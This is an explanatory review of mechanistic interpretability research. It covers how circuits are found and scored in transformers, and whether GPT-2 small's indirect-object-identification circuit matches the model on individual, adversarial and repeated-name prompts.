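# Do circuits found on narrow prompt sets predict a network's behaviour elsewhere?

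## What is a circuit, and what would it mean for one to predict new behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network by working out the computations inside it. Training produces the network's procedure as a very large collection of numbers, not as code written by a programmer. Researchers try to recover the procedure from those numbers, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled form.

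A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces one chosen behaviour when researchers switch off everything outside it. They find it using a particular set of prompts, called the discovery distribution. This set is usually narrow, with a handful of sentence templates and different words in the slots. But people who use circuits to explain a network mostly care about its behaviour on other inputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) presented the best-known circuit in a language model and gave better prediction of behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as one reason for such work. Whether circuits improve prediction depends on what a circuit is, how researchers test it, and which of several things they mean when they call it general.

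### The parts of a transformer

The language models in question are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description that best fits circuit work. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. Layers can pass information to one another only through the residual stream.

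A layer has two parts. The first contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. At each position a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and researchers say that the head "attends to" the positions with large weights. It then combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream where it is working. In symbols, the output of a head at position i is

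h_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the attention weight from i to j, and W_V and W_O are matrices that the model learned in training. The weights come from a separate calculation, which matches a "query" vector at position i against a "key" vector at each position j. Where a head attends and what it copies are therefore two different things, and one head can redirect another by changing its query.

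The second part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position without moving information between positions. Elhage and his co-workers had much less success understanding MLPs than heads, and the same is true of later work.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Researchers name its heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

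### How researchers find a circuit

To search for a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another, and a circuit is a subgraph. Researchers first choose a task that the model does well and that has a clear right answer. They then write prompts for the task and pair each one with a corrupted version that differs only in the respect they want to trace.

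The basic tool is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the outputs of its components. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's output with the saved one. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. She repeats this for every component of interest.

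The choice of counterpart prompt determines which components such a search can find. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate the parts of the model that track the prompt's language but miss those that track the landmark. The search misses any component that responds identically to both prompts, however much the behaviour depends on it.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying corrupted outputs into a normal run shows which components the behaviour needs, while copying normal outputs into a corrupted run shows which ones are enough to restore it. The two methods can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking them one at a time changes nothing, and a researcher who tried only that would conclude that neither matters.

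Ablation is the more general term for replacing a component's output in order to remove the information it carried. Three versions are common:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual average output as a kind of constant.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some reference set of prompts. It removes what varies across that set and leaves what stays constant.
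- Resample ablation substitutes the output that the component had on another prompt, usually the corrupted counterpart. This is activation patching under another name.

The choice of ablation method changes what a circuit must include. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to answer with a person's name. With zero ablation, the circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all. With mean ablation over similar sentences, the averaged activations already do this, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. The intervention itself may also produce strange behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt push the model outside its normal range, which would make conclusions drawn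 from them unreliable.

Wang and his co-workers searched largely by hand, working backwards from the logits. Newer methods automate the search. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. An algorithm scores every edge on every prompt, averages the scores over the dataset, and keeps the top-ranked edges until the circuit matches the model well enough, generally to at least 80 per cent on held-out prompts. Averaging assumes, as they point out, that the model handles every prompt in the set in the same way, and the procedure does not check that assumption.

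### Two ways to score the match

To test a finished circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare what is left with the full model. The usual yardstick is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Faithfulness then measures how closely the circuit's logit difference matches the model's, and there are two formulas in use. The older one is a plain ratio:

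faithfulness = LD(circuit) / LD(model)

The newer one takes account of how the model scores with all its components ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use this version:

faithfulness = (LD(circuit) − LD(empty)) / (LD(model) − LD(empty))

Here "empty" is the fully ablated model. In both formulas, a value of 1 means that the circuit's score matches the model's, and a value above 1 means that the circuit outscores the model. A negative ratio means that the circuit prefers the wrong answer (as long as the model prefers the right one), while a negative normalised value means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

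The ratio and the normalised formula can give the same circuit different scores. In an invented example, the full model favours "Mary" over "John" by 3.5, and the ablation uses counterparts in which the two names swap roles, so the fully ablated model favours "John" by 3.5. A circuit that favours "Mary" by 2.8 gets 0.8 on the ratio and 0.9 on the normalised formula, while a circuit with no preference gets 0 and 0.5. The formulas agree for every circuit only when the fully ablated model has no preference.

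Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes: to find the components that help with a task, and to find all the components that affect it, for better or worse. A score of 1.5 looks excellent for the first purpose, but for predicting the model it is about as bad as 0.5. Researchers also usually report an average over many prompts, so a score near 1 can hide large errors on individual prompts.

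### The indirect object circuit, step by step

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Their discovery distribution used 15 templates, filled from lists of 100 first names, 20 places and 20 objects, with the first two names in either order. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

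For the ablations, they averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. They didn't average over the IOI sentences themselves because every one of those contains a repeated name, so the averages would still have carried the information that a name was repeated into the test.

On the example prompt, the circuit works roughly as follows.

1. At the word "and", just after the first "John", previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy information about the preceding token. The position of "and" now carries a trace of "John".
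2. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write out where it stood.
3. Also at the second "John", induction heads attend to "and", which they can match because of the trace from the first step. Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence. Here their output serves as another pointer to the first "John" and another sign that the name has occurred before.
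4. At the final word "to", S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and collect this information. They then change the queries of the next group of heads, so that those heads attend less to "John".
5. Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), also working at "to", attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to into the output. With "John" suppressed, that is mostly "Mary".

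Wang and colleagues summarise all this as a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs more than once, and output the one that remains. This stated algorithm is separate from the circuit, which is a set of heads. The algorithm describes in English what the heads accomplish, and it leaves a lot out.

One omission is easy to see in their own experiments. The S-inhibition heads pass on two kinds of information, the identity of the repeated name and its position in the sentence. To separate them, the researchers patched in outputs from altered prompts. With the identity reversed and the position intact, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77, so the model still preferred "Mary". With the position reversed and the identity intact, it fell to −0.99, and the model preferred "John". A simple sum fits the results fairly well:

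logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · identity

where each term is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. (The identity term is 0 when the name is unrelated.) So the suppression runs mainly on a pointer to a place in the sentence, whereas the stated algorithm mentions only names. On the original templates the two descriptions give the same answer. They need not do so elsewhere.

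The full circuit has 26 heads. Besides those above, it includes negative name movers, which push against the right answer, and eight backup name movers. The backups surprised the researchers. When they knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying.

The isolated circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar 89.5 per cent from a rerun. The original paper also includes a harder test, called completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both alike. The circuit passed this test when the heads removed were random or made up whole classes. But a search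 for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, nearly the whole of the original logit difference, so the circuit must leave out something the model uses.

Calling the 26-head circuit "isolated" also tends to hide how much it relies on computation it doesn't explain. The researchers never ablated the MLPs when they tested the circuit, and when they separately knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

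This work dates from 2022 and concerns a model that was small even then. Researchers now run automated searches on models with billions of parameters, but the IOI circuit is still worth knowing in detail because so many later researchers have tested it.

### What "the circuit generalises" can mean

Heimersheim and Nanda state that activation patching gives no evidence about behaviour outside the prompt distribution the researcher used. Any claim that a circuit generalises therefore needs separate evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on the claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that papers use words such as "circuit" and "mechanism" for different quantities, which makes their results hard to compare. The word "generalises" can itself refer to at least four different claims.

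The weakest is component reuse, which means that the same heads and edges still matter on the new prompts. Researchers test for it by searching for a circuit again on those prompts and measuring its overlap with the original, often with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Overlap doesn't show that the components still do the same thing. Nainani and colleagues note that when a model handles a new prompt format, it may reuse the same components, those components may behave differently, or entirely different ones may take over.

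Faithful transfer is the claim that a circuit found on one set of prompts, isolated as before, still reproduces the model's output on another set. A transfer test checks this by measuring the circuit's faithfulness on the second set. If the model has two separate routes to the same answer, a circuit that captures one of them may pass the test even when the model mostly relies on the other for the new prompts.

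Researchers can also test a prediction from the algorithm the circuit is said to implement. They apply the algorithm to a new prompt by hand and check whether the model gives the same answer. Once the algorithm has been stated, this test requires no access to the model's internals. The prediction can fail even if the model still uses the circuit's components. For IOI, the obvious test is a prompt that repeats both names, because the algorithm's second step removes repeated names and so leaves none to output. The prediction can also hold where faithful transfer fails, if other components carry out the same algorithm.

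The last claim, the error forecast, is that measurements of the mechanism show in advance when the model will go wrong. A correct algorithm is not enough for this. The IOI algorithm gives the right name on every original prompt, but GPT-2 small gets 0.7 per cent of them wrong, and nothing in the algorithm's three steps indicates which. A forecaster needs some internal quantity that differs between the successes and the failures. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, looked for one in arithmetic. They located the units that a model uses for problems written in digits, and found that the engagement of those units helps to predict which problems written in words the model will solve. They concede that they cannot tell what computation the units perform, so an error forecast can work without a stated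 algorithm.

Whether a circuit found in one model also appears in another is a separate question. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when to expect this.

### How far the new inputs are from the old ones

Each of these claims must also specify which new inputs it covers. An input is off distribution for a circuit when it differs systematically from the prompts researchers used to find that circuit. Such an input isn't necessarily unusual for the model. GPT-2 small was trained on a large amount of ordinary text, so a sentence well outside the 15 IOI templates may still resemble its training data. The shifts below are ordered roughly from mild to severe.

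| Shift | Example, starting from the IOI prompt | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| New words, same template | "When Alice and Tom went to the museum, Alice gave a ticket to" | Sentence frame and task |
| New template | "At the store John ran into Mary, so John handed a drink to" | Task, and the pattern of names it relies on |
| Changed task structure | "When John, Mary and Tom went to the store, John and Tom gave a drink to" | The general kind of question |
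| New domain of decisions | An agent that has haggled over prices must now settle a custody dispute | At most, some broader disposition of the agent |

Researchers most often test whether a circuit still works when the words change. The private test set of Mueller and colleagues, for instance, uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data. This helps catch circuits that fit only particular names, but it does not test whether a circuit works in other sentence frames. Rai and colleagues call it a change of "domain" when they replace names with single-letter labels. That changes only the vocabulary, so it belongs with new words and is far from a new domain of decisions.

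Changing a prompt's template may change which circuit the model uses, even when a human reader sees only the same task reworded. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates for one grammatical task trigger different circuits in GPT-2 small.

Changing the task structure changes the relations that the stated algorithm depends on, such as how many people there are, how often each name occurs, and which of them acts. Such prompts are useful because they can distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions on all the original prompts. A new template can also change the task structure unintentionally, for example by adding a second mention of "Mary", so researchers have to count the names before they can say which shift they tested.

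What counts as the same behaviour is harder to define in a new domain of decisions than in the others. In IOI, one name is right and another is wrong, and every faithfulness score depends on the logit difference between them. An agent in a negotiation has no single correct next word. It may accept, refuse, stall or bluff, and it can phrase each of these in countless ways. Researchers have to decide what would count as the same behaviour in two negotiations before they can ask whether a mechanism from one carries over to the other.

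## How closely does a circuit match its model on single prompts of the original kind?

The 87 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit is an average, so it gives little idea of how closely the circuit matches the model on any one prompt. If a circuit already departs from its model on some prompts of the kind used to find it, a bad result on reworded prompts may have little to do with the rewording. To find out how large these departures get, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which circuit and model differ most in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*.

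### Measuring the gap on one prompt

Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two predictions give to every token in the vocabulary. If M(t) is the full model's probability for token t and C(t) is the circuit's, then

D_KL(M ‖ C) = Σ_t M(t) · ln( M(t) / C(t) )

The sum is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Each term is weighted by M(t), so the divergence grows fastest when the circuit gives very little probability to a token that the model strongly favours. When the model puts nearly all its probability on one name, the divergence is roughly −ln C(name). A divergence of 0.6 then means that the circuit gives this name a probability of about 55 per cent, while 2.5 means about 8 per cent and 5 means less than 1 per cent.

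The researchers tested three published circuits: the IOI and greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small, and the docstring circuit from a four-layer transformer without MLPs. The greater-than circuit completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94. The docstring circuit supplies the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones, then ran every clean prompt with every corrupted one, a million pairs in all, using resample ablation.

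This pairing is harsher than the one researchers used to find the circuits. In the original IOI pairs, the corrupted prompt keeps the clean prompt's place and object and changes only the names. In the original greater-than pairs, the event and the century stay the same. An appendix to the paper reports the same test with the original pairing.

| Circuit | All pairs: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Original pairing: mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
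|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

In six of the ten worst all-pairs cases for the IOI circuit, the clean prompt involves a kiss or a necklace. The other four cases all involve a basketball. When the researchers grouped all the prompts by object, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces. They suggest that components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts and become active around romantic objects, but they did not look for such components. This explanation also doesn't cover the basketball cases.

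Seven of the ten worst docstring cases use the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction is "file", a word that isn't in the clean prompt. So information from the corrupted prompt reaches the output through parts of the model that the circuit leaves out.

The greater-than circuit matches its model much more closely. Its worst cases, predictably, pair a year late in its century, such as 1694, which allows very few completions, with a corrupted prompt whose year ends in 01, which allows almost all of them. In all ten of these worst cases, the circuit's top token is still the same as the model's.

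### Whether the test was fair

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher pairing by pointing to the stated algorithm for IOI, which makes no reference to places or objects. If that were all the model did, swapping the object should change nothing. This is a reasonable test of the algorithm as an account of the whole model. But Wang and colleagues had offered the circuit as an account of how the model chooses between names when everything else stays fixed, and for that claim the original pairing is the right one. It brings the mean IOI divergence down from 5.15 to 0.59.

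Some of the all-pairs divergences also don't fit the outputs listed beside them. In the tenth-worst IOI case, the reported divergence is 13.35, yet the circuit's top token is "Erica", which is the correct name and the model's top token by a clear margin. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit's top token must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257, and even that minimum would give a divergence of only about 10.8. In the worst greater-than case, the divergence is 5.31, yet the leading scores of the model and circuit are nearly the same. Either the divergences or the listed outputs are probably wrong. The outputs listed for the original pairing do fit their divergences, which is another reason to give those results more weight.

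KL divergence also covers the entire vocabulary, whereas the IOI circuit was meant to explain the difference between two names' logits. In an invented example, the model gives "Mary" 90 per cent and "John" 3 per cent, while the circuit gives "Mary" 3 per cent, "John" 0.1 per cent and most of the rest to "them". The ratio between the names is 30 to 1 in both, so the circuit matches the model's logit difference exactly, but the KL divergence is about 3. Something like this seems to have happened in the all-pairs test. The circuit's top token is "them" in eight of the ten worst IOI cases. In one of these, the right answer, "Tiffany", comes third, still above the wrong one, "Sean".

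This defence fails with the original pairing. In all ten of the worst IOI cases the paper lists, the model picks the right name and the circuit picks the repeated one, usually by a wide margin. (The list starts at 7.07, below the maximum of 8.83, so it presumably comes from another sample.) On a prompt about Stephen and Jacob, in which Jacob gives a necklace, the model's top token is "Stephen" and the circuit's is "Jacob", more than six logits ahead of anything else. In four of the ten cases, the corrupted prompt contains one of the two names from the clean prompt, which may have interfered with the ablation, but this can't explain the other six.

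Such reversals are not always rare. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored only the choice between the two names, which removed the vocabulary problem. They used resample ablation, with corrupted prompts that could differ in place and object as well as names. The hand-built IOI circuit gave the wrong name on about 9 per cent of the prompts that GPT-2 small answered correctly.

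Rounding can also distort very small divergences. Some automated methods score each edge by the KL divergence that removing it causes, and for most edges this is so small that the rounding error can be larger than the score. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that 19.3 per cent of the edge scores for IOI in GPT-2 small were negative or more than 10 per cent off at ordinary 32-bit precision. The 1,000 top-ranked edges stayed the same, so the resulting circuits may be only slightly affected. Such rounding errors cannot explain divergences of 2 or 8.

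### How many prompts a worst-case test needs

Any search for bad cases depends on how many prompts the researcher tries, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove how many she needs to bound a high percentile, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Let x_p be the true p-th percentile, the value below which a fraction p of all divergences fall. The researcher draws n independent pairs, sorts their divergences from low to high, and takes the one in position k = ⌈(p + ε) · n⌉, where ε is a small safety margin and the brackets mean rounding up. This value is too low only if at least k of her draws fell below x_p. Each draw does so with probability p, so the number of such draws follows a binomial distribution:

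Pr(chosen value ≥ x_p) = Pr(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1)

Suppose a researcher wants to bound the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence. According to the paper's table, she needs 1,282 samples. Since k = ⌈0.96 × 1,282⌉ = 1,231, she reports the 1,231st-smallest divergence, which is the 52nd-largest. On average, about 1,218 of the samples will fall below the true 95th percentile, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the chance that 1,231 or more fall below it is roughly 5 per cent. A cruder formula based on Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a confidence of 1 − exp(−2nε²) for n samples and a margin of ε, and requires 14,979 samples for the same result.

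The all-pairs experiment used each clean prompt a thousand times, so its million pairs are not independent. If they count as only 1,000 draws, the confidence for the same percentile and margin is 92 per cent. The million pairs in the original-pairing test were independent, so its 99th percentile of 2.49 is very reliable.

The result bounds a percentile of the divergence, not the worst case. Even if a bound on the 95th percentile is correct, up to 5 per cent of prompts may exceed it by any amount. The largest divergence in a sample does not bound the worst case either, because other prompts may diverge more. The percentile bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample.

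### How much of the score comes from the ablation

Scores based on the logit difference avoid the vocabulary problem, but they also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Miller and colleagues list six choices that every ablation test involves, such as whether to replace whole components or single connections, and which token positions to include. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

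Miller and colleagues then varied how the IOI circuit was tested. Wang and colleagues had got their 87 per cent by replacing whole heads with their mean outputs at specific token positions. The score fell when Miller and colleagues ablated at every position. Resample ablation also gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score. When they did this at specific positions, the median was well over 100 per cent, which they find worrying because this version of the test is closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed. The circuit also scored higher on prompts that open "John and Mary", with John as the giver, than on those that open "Mary and John".

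Testing single connections may not always raise the score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components during a test can make a circuit look better than it is, because information can flow along connections that the search did not select.

Miller and colleagues argue that the correct circuit depends on the ablation method as well as the prompts. They show this with tiny transformers compiled from short programs, so that the true computation is known. One of these models computes the share of tokens so far that are "x", and has a connection that carries only information about token position, which is the same on every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit can omit the connection. Earlier researchers had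 searched for circuits with resample ablation and then scored the results against the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation method for both, all three search algorithms they tried recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

The result also depends on whether the ratio is taken before or after averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher figure. Two invented prompts show why. On the first, the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3. On the second, the model's is 0.1 and the circuit's is 1. The ratio of the averages is 0.98, which suggests a close match. But the separate ratios are 0.75 and 10, which average about 5.4.

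On the real IOI prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting both the average and the worst case.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* explains the outliers in a way that is less damaging to the circuits. In its experiments, the most extreme scores tend to occur where the model's own preference, which the formula divides by, is close to zero. On these prompts the absolute gap between circuit and model is usually small. The extreme scores persist even when the researchers find a separate circuit for every prompt, so they don't simply come from averaging over prompts that need different circuits. In one case the error was 0.27 with only 31 edges in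 the circuit and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew.

This explains the scores in the tens of thousands, but not the ten original-pairing cases of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, because KL divergence involves no such division and the model had a clear preference in each case. Prompts on which the model barely prefers one name also matter for predicting its answers, since a small gap between circuit and model can reverse the outcome there.

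### The prompts that the model gets wrong

In the worst cases so far, the model was right and the circuit was wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked mainly at the reverse. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 on which it preferred the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. They then measured how often the circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model got right and wrong.

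Under mean ablation, the hand-built circuit had a normalised faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the model's correct answers but on only 15.2 per cent of its errors. Because the model rarely makes errors, the overall agreement was still about 98.8 per cent. A rule that always gives the right name, using no information about the network, would agree with the model 99.1 per cent of the time.

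Resample ablation raised agreement on errors to 40.6 per cent, but lost the 9 per cent of correct answers mentioned above. Automated searches did not solve the problem either. One method chose edges to match the model's full output, including its errors, but its 6,498-edge circuit reproduced only 41.7 per cent of the errors under mean ablation.

The hand-built circuit for IOI reproduces the model's errors much less often than its correct answers, and near-ties explain little of this gap. When the researchers compared errors with correct answers on which the model's preference was equally weak, the circuit still matched 94.9 per cent of the correct answers and 14.8 per cent of the errors. Near-ties explain more of the gap on some of the multiple-choice science questions in the same study.

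The model errors that the circuit failed to reproduce depended partly on the object. Zhang and colleagues added outputs from omitted heads to the circuit, choosing 63 combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 model errors, the circuit's agreement with the model on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. With random additions of the same structure, agreement on errors reached at most 41.3 per cent.

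Zhang and colleagues then traced the 137 extra errors that the larger circuit reproduced. When they replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with the information for "snack", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 cases. In 68 of those, the correction vanished if they held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed. So information about the object reaches these heads, which suppress the repeated name, and sometimes weakens the suppression. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had guessed at this kind of outside influence, but Zhang and colleagues found it by studying the model's errors rather than prompts about romance. They cannot say which property of the object causes it.

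Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found a much larger object effect in the model itself. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts, let it continue each one freely, and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. Across five random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was between 75 and 93 per cent.

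They looked for a cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature that best separated failures from successes was labelled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model was confusing two senses of "keys". Their own checks weakened this explanation. Removing the feature did not improve accuracy on the keys prompts, which went from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. The feature ranked first in only one of the five samples. The raw activations also predicted failure as well as the best 100 features did. This seems to be mostly because both show whether the prompt contains "keys".

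Their failures are not comparable with the 884 errors of Zhang and colleagues. Accuracy was 79.7 per cent in free continuation, against about 99 per cent when researchers compare only the two names, and the audit does not report which wrong words the model produced. After "gave the keys to", the model could easily produce "the", as in "the keys to the house", and so fail without mixing up the two people. A circuit that explains the choice between two names does not explain whether the model will produce a name at all.

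## What happens to the indirect object circuit when the prompt breaks its algorithm?

The stated algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) outputs the one name that isn't repeated. The original templates all mention the giver twice and the recipient once, so exactly one name is always unrepeated. Nainani and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and its circuit on prompts that repeat the recipient's name too.

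### Prompts with no name left over

Their DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object twice. One of them adds "Mary was happy" to the standard prompt just before John gives the drink. TripleIO prompts mention it three times, as this one would if it then added that Mary sat down. "Mary" is still the sensible answer in both cases, since John is giving the drink.

On the DoubleIO prompt, the algorithm lists Mary, John, Mary and John, removes both names as duplicates, and has no name left. But Wang and colleagues also described the task more loosely, as predicting whichever of the two names isn't the subject of the last clause. This rule gives "Mary" on both new kinds of prompt. The two rules agree on every original prompt, so those prompts couldn't show which rule describes GPT-2 small better.

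Nainani and colleagues measured the average logit difference for the full model and for the isolated 26-head circuit. Faithfulness here is the ratio of the two.

| Measure | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference of the full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference of the isolated circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

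A logit difference of d means that the right name is e^d times as likely as the wrong one. On DoubleIO, the model's logit difference of 2.118 makes "Mary" about 8 times as likely as the other name, which is a probability of 89 per cent if only those two names are considered. On TripleIO, the ratio is about 3.4 for the model (77 per cent) and about 24 for the circuit (96 per cent).

GPT-2 small usually gets these prompts right, although the algorithm gives no answer for them. But each extra "Mary" weakens the model's preference for the right name, and the isolated circuit doesn't show this weakening. It even scores slightly higher on TripleIO than on the original prompts. The looser rule doesn't explain the weakening either, because it gives the same name with the same confidence however often Mary appears.

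### Why the isolated circuit does better than the model

The explanation lies in how researchers isolate the circuit. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, each of the circuit's 26 heads keeps its real output only at the token position where it performs its function on the original prompts. Everywhere else, researchers replace the head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Counted this way, the circuit makes up 1.1 per cent of all combinations of head and token position, according to Wang and colleagues.

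Adding "Mary was happy" to the prompt creates token positions where the circuit has no heads. Nainani and colleagues call the result "S2 hacking", after S2, the usual label for the second mention of the subject. The difference between the model and the circuit grows from one group of heads to the next.

1. In the full model, duplicate token heads work at every position, so they can flag the second "Mary" as a repeat just as they flag the second "John". In the isolated circuit, they keep their real output only at the second "John". The subject is the only repeated name that can get through.
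2. The induction heads have the same restriction. The previous token heads that supply them keep their output only after the first "John", so the circuit loses this second route for flagging "Mary" too.
3. In the full model, the S-inhibition heads can pick up signals against both names. In the circuit, the position of the second "Mary" carries averaged head outputs from sentences without repeats, which leaves only the signal against "John".
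4. The name movers in the full model therefore get some push away from "Mary" as well as from "John", and the margin between the names shrinks. In the circuit they get a push away from "John" alone, and they copy "Mary" about as strongly as on an ordinary prompt.

In effect, the ablation makes the circuit process the new prompt like an original one, and it may even make the task easier. Ablating heads doesn't remove the words themselves from the residual stream, so the name movers can still attend to each "Mary", and a TripleIO prompt contains three to copy from. This could be why the circuit scores higher on TripleIO than on DoubleIO, though the averages alone can't confirm it.

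Nainani and colleagues present S2 hacking as the reason the circuit generalises to prompts on which the algorithm should fail. But S2 hacking depends on the ablation, so it explains only the success of the isolated circuit. The full model also answers "Mary", even though its duplicate token heads have access to the second "Mary". S2 hacking therefore can't be the reason the circuit generalises.

Zhang and colleagues found that the omitted positions matter on ordinary IOI prompts too. Their enlarged circuit restores the outputs of five first-layer heads at the recipient's name, and it reproduced 137 more of the model's errors than the original circuit did. These outputs change the keys that later heads use to find that name. When Zhang and colleagues copied only the altered keys at the recipient's name, "Mary", into the original circuit, it reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Copying the altered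 keys at either mention of "John" reproduced none. The original circuit therefore omits processing at the recipient's name that sometimes decides the answer, even when that name occurs only once.

### What the full model does with a second "Mary"

In 2022, Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small tells the two people apart by detecting duplicates, repeating both names should cause errors. They tested this by adding a middle sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day". The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which the model scored the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent.

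A control ruled out the extra sentence itself as the cause. When the middle sentence mentioned John instead, so that his name appeared three times and Mary's once, the logit difference rose slightly to 3.64 and the error rate fell to 0.4 per cent.

The researchers could not fully explain the result, but they saw that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John". Neither the original prompts nor the three-name prompts used for ablation contain a second "Mary", so their analysis did not cover this pattern.

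A forum post independently describes the same gap in the algorithm and reports a test of a milder way of repeating the name. In these prompts, John and Mary go to a park with either a neutral name ("Cedar Park") or Mary's name ("Mary Park"). Across 128 matched pairs, the second "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average. Accuracy fell from 95.4 to 94.5 per cent, a change of about one prompt.

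From "Mary" in "Mary Park", the duplicate token heads still put a little over half of their attention on the earlier "Mary", compared with almost none in the control prompts. But the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". Two of them shifted noticeably towards the park but still attended more to "John".

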